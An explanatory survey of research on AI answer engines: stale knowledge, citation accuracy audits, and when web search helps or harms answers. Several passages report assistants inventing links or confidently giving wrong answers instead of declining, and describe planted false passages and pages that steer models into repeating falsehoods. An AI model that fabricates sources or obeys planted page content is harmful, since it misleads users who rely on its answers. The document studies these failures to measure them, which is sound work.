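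Calibration tests usually assume that the right answer stays the same. In the earlier example of offices that change hands every four years on average, a model's accuracy fell from 99% to about 77% in a year while its confidence stayed at 99%. Its ECE would rise from zero to 0.22 without any change in the model.

The main tests barely measure whether models know when their memory is out of date. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions depend on information that first became public in 2025, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* leaves out claims whose truth changes over time. A model could do very well on both tests and still be confidently wrong about who is prime minister this year.

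In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested the problem by asking six small open models 3,511 dated questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. The models' training cutoffs ranged from September 2022 to June 2024, so many of the facts had since changed.

The usual signs of uncertainty were almost useless for picking out the changed facts. The entropy of the model's word probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.53, and agreement in meaning across ten repeated answers had 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Methods that read signs of truth or uncertainty from inside the model did little better, at 0.53 to 0.57.

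Outdated answers tended to be less confident than right ones. Average entropy was 1.12 for right answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for invented names. But the ranges overlapped so much that a filter for high entropy missed 55% of the outdated answers, and 31% of them were more confident than a typical right answer. The filter is more likely to catch an invented name than the name of a former office-holder.

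Elbadry and colleagues had more success with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise changed facts from the model's internal activity. It reached an average AUROC of 0.89 on facts it had not seen in training. They tested it only on questions about years after each model's cutoff, so it couldn't score well just by detecting a late date.

The probe's success is surprising because a model can't have stored a resignation that happened after its training. When the researchers strengthened the signal inside the models, the outdated name became less likely relative to the current one. They conclude that the signal reflects competition between possible names, not staleness itself. The probe may therefore be detecting facts that were likely to change, whether or not they did.

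A company could build such a probe into its own assistant, but a developer who uses another company's closed model usually can't see its internal activity. Nobody has shown that the method works on the largest models. For the facts in this test, the simpler rule of always searching on current matters would be enough.

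## How accurate the citations of answer engines are

A link helps the reader only if the page supports the claim. Researchers and journalists have been auditing citations since 2023, and they keep finding many that don't. The failure rates they report vary from about 11% to 90%, mainly because they count different things.

### Recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. Here is an invented answer about London's Tower Bridge that cites three pages, A, B and C.

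| Statement | Pages cited | Fully backed? | Good citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1894 | A and C | Yes, by both | 2 of 2 |
| It took eight years to build | A and B | Yes, by A | 1 of 2 |
| Horace Jones designed it | B | No, though C names him | 0 of 1 |
| Steam engines once powered its lifting roadway | None | No | – |

Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

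All four statements happen to be true, so this answer would not mislead a reader who trusted it. Recall and precision measure how much of an answer a reader could check by following its links, so an answer with perfect scores can still be wrong if the pages it cites are wrong.

An assistant can raise precision at the expense of recall, or the reverse. If it cited only page A, and only for the opening date, precision would be 100% but recall would fall to 25%. If it attached all three pages to every statement, recall would rise to 75%, but precision would be only 33% (4 of 12 citations).

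Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang used these measures in the first major audit, in 2023. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reports their results for Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that needed support, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The audit is now mostly of historical interest because Neeva has closed its search engine and Bing Chat has become Copilot.

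### Tests with news

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, describes a narrower test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The excerpts were easy to trace because the researchers used only those that returned the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

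When the tools couldn't identify an article, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. Paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools invented links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites. A publisher's licensing deal with the AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

Few people use an assistant to trace an excerpt, so the test is a poor measure of how often links in ordinary answers fail. It better reflects whether publishers get credit, because a link to a copied article supports a claim as well as a link to the original but sends readers to another site.

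The broadcasters' study described earlier used real questions from audiences. Its full results are in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) wrote with the BBC. Broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists then rated each answer on five criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. The main figures cover 2,709 answers.

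Sourcing contributed most to the 45% failure rate given earlier. 31% of answers had significant issues with sourcing, 20% with accuracy, and 14% with missing context. If minor issues count too, 81% of answers had a problem.

The sourcing figure combines several faults. An answer could fail because its source didn't contain the claim, because it had no source at all, or because it credited a broadcaster in a way that nobody could verify. Gemini did far worse than the others:

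| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it used phrases such as "according to" a broadcaster without linking to that broadcaster's work. The questions may have encouraged this, because each began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to its work. People don't usually add such a request when they ask about the news, so Gemini may do better in ordinary use.

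The journalists also checked quotations, which most citation audits leave out. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying "drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article it cited, she had said "savage pay cuts". The meaning is nearly the same, so an audit limited to whether the page supports the claim would probably miss the misquotation.

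### Checking answers claim by claim

In the largest audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 single factual claims, compare each claim with the text of the cited pages, and assign the claim one of five verdicts.

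| Verdict | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Loosely supported | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Cited pages disagree | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Contradicted | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a loop around it, without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
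| Not mentioned | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

Claims that received one of the last three verdicts make up the 11% that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Claims missing from the pages were about 2.6 times as common as claims that a page contradicted.

This method leniently accepts support from any page the overview cites, so it measures neither recall nor precision as defined above. In the Tower Bridge example, it would count the statement about Horace Jones as supported because page C names him, and the answer would score 75% instead of 50%. A typical overview cites eight pages, so a reader who wants to check one claim may have to look through several of them, and the 11% figure does not account for that effort.

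The method also makes Google look worse than it is because the researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites, which account for about 14% of the links. They calculate that if such pages backed every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is too generous, since a video that backs a claim doesn't remove the contradiction on another page. If the pages backed only the unmentioned claims, the rate would fall to about 6.7%.

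Only 48% of claims on climate topics had support, because many of the queries were about the day's forecast and the figures had changed by the time the researchers collected the pages. Health claims had the highest rate of support, at 95%.

The judge was Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI. People reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They accepted all 60 unfavourable verdicts, so the failures it found are probably real. Both mistakes were overly generous verdicts among the 40 favourable ones. Favourable verdicts make up 89% of the total, so if even a few percent of them should have been unfavourable, the rate of unsupported claims would be noticeably higher than 11%.

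Citations have been less accurate in medical answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues used an automated tool, SourceCheckup, to check answers to medical questions. Depending on the model, 50–90% of responses contained something that the cited sources did not fully support. About 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support even when it could search the web.

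### Longer reports and harder questions

Several companies offer "deep research" modes, which search many times and write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared these modes with ordinary AI search on 303 questions. Of these, 168 came from a site about public controversies and included many one-sided questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

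For each answer, the researchers made two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid showed which sources each statement cited, and the other showed which sources supported it, as judged by GPT-5. A citation is good if it is marked in both grids. The researchers use "citation accuracy" to mean precision, the share of all citations that are good. The grids also show how many relevant statements were not supported by any listed source, whether or not the statement cited it.

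| System, August 2025 | Citations that back their statement | Relevant statements with no support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Some of these figures are hard to believe. An average Perplexity report had about six citations, three or four of which supported their statements. It also had about seven relevant statements, and if 97.5% of those were unsupported, only about one report in six contained even one supported relevant statement. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

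The judge, GPT-5, was less reliable than the one Xu and colleagues used. On 100 checks, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human annotators. If half the checks were of supported statements, GPT-5 and the annotators would have agreed about 81% of the time. A perfect system would score only 81% if the judge wrongly rejected 19% of good citations, so GPT-5's deep research may have been much closer to perfect than its score of 79% implies.

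Martinez warns against letting a model judge its own answers, and here GPT-5 judged a GPT-5 product that ranked first. But another GPT-5 product came last on citation accuracy, so a bias towards its own answers can't explain much of the ranking. The same model can cite well or badly depending on the product around it.

### Why the failure rates differ

Put side by side, the audits seem to contradict one another.

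| Audit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023 | A sentence that its citations don't fully support | 48.5% |
| SourceCheckup, 2025 | A medical response with anything not fully supported | 50–90% |
| SourceCheckup, GPT-4o with search | A single unsupported statement | about 30% |
| EBU, 2025 | A news answer with a significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| DeepTRACE, 2025 | A citation that doesn't back its statement | 21–69% |
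| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | A claim that the cited pages don't support | 11% |

The failure rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per overview. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims were unsupported, but in the same data, 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, because an average overview has about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of being supported, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would have no unsupported claims. The actual figure was 42%, which suggests that unsupported claims are concentrated in some of the overviews.

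Even researchers mix up these units. Xu and colleagues describe SourceCheckup's 50–90% as a share of statements, but it was a share of whole responses. The error makes their own 11% look like a much bigger improvement than it is.

The questions matter almost as much. In the broadcasters' study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. An auditor could get almost any rate between those two by choosing different questions. The DeepTRACE questions are deliberately hard, in that they invite one-sided answers or need several searches. About half of the trending queries Xu and colleagues used were about sport.

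Google also chooses when to answer. It showed an overview for only 13.7% of the trending queries, and says it shows one when it has high confidence in the quality of the response. The 11% therefore comes from queries that Google had selected as suitable. The assistants in the broadcasters' study refused only 0.5% of questions, so their error rate includes their mistakes on unsuitable questions.

Finally, judges apply different standards. A journalist may mark down a link to a weak or irrelevant source even if the page contains the claim, while a language model that checks only whether the page supports the claim will pass it. The broadcasters' journalists also have an interest in how assistants treat their work, which could have made them stricter than other readers, though it doesn't make their ratings wrong.

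All the audits found failures often enough that a reader will meet them regularly, though none of these rates can serve as a single error rate for AI citations. A person who reads ten of Google's overviews should expect about six to contain a claim that the cited pages don't support, or about four if social media and video pages support every claim they possibly could.

The lower figure is only a guess, because Xu and colleagues calculated that allowance for claims and not for whole overviews.

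### Whether citations are improving

The BBC has come closest to running the same test twice. It put news questions to the same four assistants in December 2024 and again in May and June 2025. The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. If the answers are independent, the margin of error on that 14-point fall is about 8 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error.

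Sourcing improved for three of the four assistants. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The BBC had also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones. The Tow Center found that paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones, so the switch may not make the improvement more impressive, even though paid versions are usually better.

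A comparison over a longer period is much weaker. In 2023, 48.5% of sentences lacked full support, and in 2026, 11% of Google's claims did. Part of that gap arises because the first figure counts sentences and the second counts claims, and a sentence can contain several claims. If each claim independently has an 89% chance of support, about 30% of sentences with three claims would lack full support, which is still well below 48.5%. Better products may explain the rest, but so may easier questions and the more lenient rule of accepting support from any cited page.

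These results also go out of date quickly. The broadcasters tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have long since replaced. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started something similar. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report in a planned series, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. They found that models were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Repeating one fixed set of questions for years would show progress much more clearly than comparing audits with different designs.

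### Missing citations

An assistant can also read a useful page and never cite it. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Strauss and colleagues compared the pages each model appeared to visit with the pages it cited. The study covered roughly 14,000 conversations on LMArena, a site where people compare models. Strauss and colleagues found a substantial difference, which they called an attribution gap, and its size varied by model.

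Citing fewer pages than the model opened is a fault only if the uncited pages support claims in the answer. A model may open ten pages and rightly cite only three if the other seven are useless.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. For between 14% and 53% of all claims, depending on the assistant and the setting, the cited pages didn't support the claim but other pages that the search had returned did.

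For ChatGPT, these claims were nearly as accurate as the cited ones. They scored 3.33 for factuality, against 3.47 for claims that their own citations supported and 3.35 for claims that another cited page supported. Claims with no support in any of the pages were less factual. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a claim is wrong, but it still leaves the reader unable to check the claim and the publisher without credit. (The researchers can't tell whether the model used the uncited page or simply remembered the same fact.)

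Some products list sources that they don't attach to any statement. In the DeepTRACE test, You.com's deep research listed 57 sources per report on average, but didn't cite about two-thirds of them for any particular statement. GPT-5's deep research listed 18 and cited all of them. A long list can make a report look well researched, but it gives little help to a reader who wants to check one sentence.

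Citation audits usually leave out answers written without a search. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent 380 mental-health requests to each of three models with search available. Perplexity's Sonar searched every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned search data for 88% of requests, and GPT-5.4 mini searched for 50%. When GPT-5.4 mini didn't search, it still wrote answers averaging more than 1,300 characters, with no citations. An audit could therefore rate such a model's citations as highly precise even though half its answers had none.

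### Different citations on every run

If a reader asks the same question twice, the assistant may cite different pages. Researchers often measure the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages cited in both answers divided by the number cited in either. If two answers cite six pages each and share four, they cite eight different pages, and the similarity is 4/8, or 0.5.

Martinez reports that Schulte and colleagues followed four engines for 45 days and found that each engine's list of sources had an average similarity of about 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next. For lists of equal length, this means between half and three-fifths of the sources reappear. The similarity was much the same when a question was repeated within 24 hours.

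Tannenbaum found an average turnover of 67% between two consecutive days in June 2026. Turnover here is 1 minus the similarity, so the similarity was 0.33 and about half the pages reappeared. The result comes from only 15 commercial questions about software. Different engines had far less in common, with 85% of pairs sharing no cited page for the same question on the same day.

Citations vary between runs of the same query largely because of the engines, which choose words partly at random and may retrieve different pages each time. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent the same queries about bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins to Perplexity, SearchGPT and Gemini, daily for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The content of the cited pages had mostly not changed, so changes on the web were not the main cause of the variation. Sielinski and Tannenbaum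 both work for companies with a commercial interest in how AI products cite websites, but their results agree with those of Schulte and colleagues.

This makes small differences between websites' shares of citations unreliable. In one of Sielinski's samples of 200 queries about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations and Runner's World about 6%. The margin of error ran from 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and from 4% to 8% for Runner's World. Because these ranges overlap so much, the sample can't show which site SearchGPT cites more.

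A change of source isn't an error in itself, since many pages can support the same birth date. But a reader who repeats a question to find a page again may not find it. Changes of source also limit what an audit can conclude about a single answer. DeepTRACE collected one answer to each question from each system. Its averages over 303 questions may be fairly steady, but a citation that failed in one run might have passed in the next.

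Some newer studies plan for this. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) ran each of 80 queries 20 times on ChatGPT's website and 20 times through OpenAI's developer interface. The repeated runs made it possible to count how often ChatGPT cited a page, not just whether it did so in a single run. Testing the website and the developer interface separately also matters, because many audits test the developer interface while most readers use the website.

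### References written from memory

Some of these figures are bad, but references from memory are even less accurate. *MagTrace* (2026) compared references from search with references from memory on a specialised task. A model had to state a material's magnetic order (the pattern in which its atoms' magnetic moments line up) and cite papers for it. The researchers scored whether each paper existed, was eligible and supported the claim.

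| How the model found its papers | Citation score | Abstracts that contradicted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.425 | 17% (21 of 122) |
| One search | 0.812 | 5% (65 of 1,274) |
| Full search agent | 0.867 | 7% (36 of 550) |

A single search nearly doubled the score, and running the model as a full agent raised it only slightly more. When the model answered from memory, it usually cited a paper by title alone. For 25% of the magnetic orders whose citations the researchers could look up, none of the titles led to a paper in the databases.

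The subject is obscure, so it is a hard test of memory. Smith and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that a large model would do much better on references about a popular topic such as climate change, but people are more likely to need help finding papers on obscure topics.

An assistant that searches can still invent references. In the broadcasters' study, Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini linked to pages that did not exist, and so did some of the tools the Tow Center tested. But an app can remove such links automatically by comparing them with the list of pages it retrieved.

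Real papers that contradict the claim are harder to catch. In the *MagTrace* test, a program that checked only whether a paper existed would have accepted all 21 contradicted citations that the model made from memory and all 101 that it made after searching. To reject them, a person or program has to read at least the abstract.

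## When searching makes an answer worse

Searching does the most harm when it returns pages with false information or when the question has no answer. In both cases, the search results give the model material for a confident reply it might not otherwise have written. For recent and obscure facts, though, searching usually helps far more than it hurts.

### Questions that have no answer

*Over-Searching in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half had answers. The others asked about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The researchers matched each of these three groups with answerable questions on similar subjects. On the unanswerable questions,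 a model succeeded if it declined, expressed doubt or asked for the missing detail.

| Group | Right on answerable questions, without → with search | Declined unanswerable ones, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Missing detail | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |
| Overall | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

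Searching raised accuracy by about 13 points and lowered how often the assistant correctly declined to answer by 7 points. If inventing an answer counts the same as missing one, always searching lowers the total score only when more than about two-thirds of the questions have no answer. If inventing an answer counts five times as much, that threshold drops to about 28%.

Even the 7-point fall is due in large part to one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell from an average of 52.7% to 50.2%, while their accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.7%. The model that graded the answers agreed with human annotators only 84% of the time, so its mistakes could account for that 2.5-point fall.

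Xie and colleagues conclude that the problem is worse in models that reason at length. The evidence is clearest for cost, which they measure as

cost per correct response = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

where g is the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads and s the number of searches. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, this cost went from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy rose by half a point and abstention fell by 1.2 points, or about seven questions. A deep research version cost about 38,900 per correct response. That is 221 times the cost of GPT-4o-mini without search, but a fairer comparison is with o4-mini using an ordinary search tool, which cost about a thirty-eighth as much.

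The evidence on abstention is mixed. With search, o4-mini correctly declined to answer slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason at length. But when the researchers let o4-mini search up to 19 times, most of the gain in accuracy came from the first search, and accuracy stopped improving after about the seventh, while abstention kept getting worse.

### How the results affect the decision to answer

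The researchers also had six of the models search four different collections.

| Collection | Right answers | Declined correctly | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia from 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia from 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

Poor search results mainly made the models search more. Accuracy barely changed, even with a copy of Wikipedia that was seven years out of date, so most of the answerable questions were probably about old facts. The study is therefore a poor guide to how much searching helps with recent facts.

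The live web gave the most right answers and the fewest correct refusals. One likely reason is that people write about what is known, so few pages explain that nobody can know who will win a future World Cup, or that tigers don't lay eggs. Models declined only 16–20% of the unanswerable questions when the relevant results all seemed to support an answer, compared with 89–99% when they all indicated that there was no answer. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for these questions indicated that there was no answer.

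Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model declines an unanswerable one. Xie and colleagues tested this only on GPT-4o-mini, asking the same final question after up to eight others. As the number of answerable earlier questions grew, the model became less likely to decline an unanswerable final question. When the earlier questions were unanswerable too, it declined about as often as before, or slightly more. A user who has just had several good answers may therefore be more likely to get an invented one.

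### Searches the model didn't need

Many searches neither help nor harm. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed two seven-billion-parameter search agents. At every step where an agent had searched, they asked it to answer the same sub-question from memory and the text so far. R1-Searcher could have answered without searching at 20.2% of its search steps, and Search-R1 at 27.7%.

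The agents did worse when they didn't search. R1-Searcher was wrong at 63% of the steps where it didn't search, and Search-R1 at 34%. One wrong step can make the whole answer wrong, so a developer who simply told these agents to search less would probably make their answers worse.

Wu and colleagues instead changed the training reward for a smaller agent so that a right answer counted only if the agent had also given every word of its search queries a probability above 0.4. Needless searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%, but errors at steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, and average accuracy rose from 30.9% to 34.4%.

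### How a page overrides or distracts a model

Searching is riskier when a page contradicts what the model remembers. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test in which small models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families read a passage with a false answer planted in it. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the false answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were right.

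In the other cases, the passage may not always have overridden a correct memory. The same models got 53–73% of these questions right when given the correct passage, but some of the answers may never have been in their memory. The result still shows that small models have little protection against a well-written false page. The paper cites an earlier finding by Wan and colleagues that models choose evidence by its relevance to the question, not its credibility, and a planted page can be perfectly relevant.

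The same tendency to follow a page helps when the page is right. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested models on documents whose contents change over time. When answering from memory, models accepted a false premise planted in the question 65% of the time and gave the correct value only 14% of the time. When given the correct document, they could reject false premises they otherwise accepted.

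Irrelevant passages can also distract a model. A passage about someone with a similar name, for example, can make the wrong name more likely. Distraction may have contributed to the losses that Wang and colleagues found when a small model searched on every question. Xie and colleagues tested mostly larger models, which lost only about a point when they used noisy web text instead of Wikipedia, so they may be less easily distracted.

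A model can mishandle an ambiguous question even if every passage it retrieves is accurate and relevant, as in Kim's example of Georgia's capital. Searching isn't the main cause of this mistake, though. Even without searching, models handled questions with a missing detail correctly only 28% of the time.

### What answer engines read

How often these problems arise depends on which pages the engines find. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract the text of 19,154 of the 26,266 pages cited, and the detector Pangram classed about 16% of the extracted texts as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures for individual engines are probably too low, because they are shares of all the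 pages each engine cited, apparently including some whose text the researchers couldn't extract.

The detector made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts from before 2022. But it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same share of AI-generated pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23%. That estimate is rough, because Allaham and Diakopoulos had to assume that all 105 articles were AI-generated, and the detector may do better or worse on other kinds of pages.

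An AI-generated page can be accurate. Some of the pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, where a researcher may have used AI to help write up real results. But a model may present another model's mistake as independent evidence. One site the engines cited, factually.co, is by its own description an imperfect "AI-powered research tool".

Scam shopping sites can do more direct harm. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products. Risky sites, including some that impersonated real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. The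 problem was worst for small brands, presumably because fewer genuine pages compete with the fake ones.

It is also easier to plant false information about subjects that few pages cover. Landymore describes how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users, falsely, that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. There was probably little else on the subject for ChatGPT to retrieve. Martinez reviewed 45 studies of attempts to influence answer engines and found strong evidence that changing a page can change the answer once the engine has retrieved that page. None of the studies showed a lasting way to get a page retrieved across different engines, so on a topic with many good pages, someone who plants a false one still has to get it retrieved.

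In other settings the sources are much better. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which nearly 99% of the sources the models cited were rated generally credible. Most of the claims were old enough for fact-checkers to have already checked them, and the most cited source was PolitiFact, whose checks the researchers used as the standard.

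### News answers before and after web search

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false stories in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the chatbots' answers from August 2024, when many couldn't search, with those from August 2025, when most could.

| Answer | August 2024 | August 2025 |
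|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard emphasises the first row. The last row, which follows from the other two because NewsGuard sorts every response into one of these three categories, shows that correct answers also became more common. Both kinds of answer increased because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. But the false share of the answers they gave also rose, from 26% to 35%.

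NewsGuard blames the rise in false answers on web search drawing on polluted sources, but the results for individual chatbots don't fully fit that explanation. According to Euronews (2025), Perplexity's rate of false answers rose from 0% to 46%, although search was already central to the product in 2024. Claude's rate was 10% in 2025, unchanged from a year earlier according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Axios also notes that in 2024 companies had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics, so a change in that training could explain part of the rise.

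Results also vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts the share of answers that were false or missing at 25%, down from 40% in June. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the share that were false at a little over 28% in January 2026. Separating the effect of search from the choice of stories would take several months of data on each side.

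False stories spread most easily before reliable reports exist. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, six of 11 chatbots tested by NewsGuard repeated the false claim that China had sent military aid to Iran by cargo plane. Perplexity's automated account on X cited "multiple credible reports".

A more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), is more encouraging. Journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often. All the stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so a model without search would have had little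 or no information about most of them.

Chatbots can still get a claim wrong after a correction has been published. Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors over five months, some of them after it had published a fact check. For instance, two versions of Gemini still called a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real. Most of the errors were about images and videos, so the models may have failed to recognise the picture, and better web pages wouldn't necessarily have helped. The list also doesn't show how often chatbots make errors. In Full Fact's separate ten-week benchmark, no model repeated the core misinformation behind the sensitive civic questions, though some gave outdated facts as current.

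### Where searching helps most

The losses look small next to the gains on questions that models can't answer from memory.

| Questions | Models | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised chemistry | 11 large models | 37% | 81% |
| Documents that change over time | A Claude model | 26% | 58% |
| PopQA, famous to obscure subjects | A 3-billion-parameter Qwen | 11% | 39% |
| TriviaQA, general trivia | The same Qwen | 29% | 54% |

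The chemistry result comes from *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,186 questions. The models could search up to five times and wrote a partial answer before each new query. They did better this way than when they were given the exact passages the questions came from, when they scored 69%. Some of that advantage may come from the extra writing, since GPT-4o wrote about 10 tokens per answer when it had the passages and about 450 when it searched. The collection they searched also contained everything needed to answer the questions, which the web may not.

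Models sometimes answer incorrectly even with the right document. In *Time Present and Time Past*, models answered 34% of the items correctly without a document and another 37% only when given the correct one. They got the remaining 29% wrong even with it. Searching could therefore help with at most about 37% of such questions, and only if it found the right version of the document.

Xie and colleagues' results also suggest that searching helps least on the questions models answer best from memory. Searching added 19.5 points in the group of answerable questions where models got 41% right from memory, but only 6.8 points in the group where they got 74% right.

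### Choosing between a page and memory

Much of the harm on unanswerable questions is easy to undo. Xie and colleagues added a few examples of good refusals to the instructions of six models that could search. Correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 63.4%, well above the same models' 52.5% without search, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.8 points. Adding ten artificial documents per question, written to say that it had no answer, helped much less, possibly in part because the search ranked them too low.

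Instructions offer less protection against false pages, because a misleading passage makes the question look answerable. The assistant has to judge how far to trust the page. Suppose memory and a page disagree and one of them is right. Let m be the chance that memory is right on this kind of question and r the chance that this kind of page is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that the page is the right one is

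r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + m(1 − r)]

The table uses invented values for m and r.

| | Reliable page (r = 0.98) | Doubtful page (r = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact (m = 0.95) | 72% | 11% |
| Fact that may have changed (m = 0.60) | 97% | 61% |

A doubtful page should rarely overturn a settled fact, but it can reasonably overturn an old memory of who holds an office. It is hard to estimate how reliable a page or a memory is. Ten sites that copy one false story provide no more evidence than one site.

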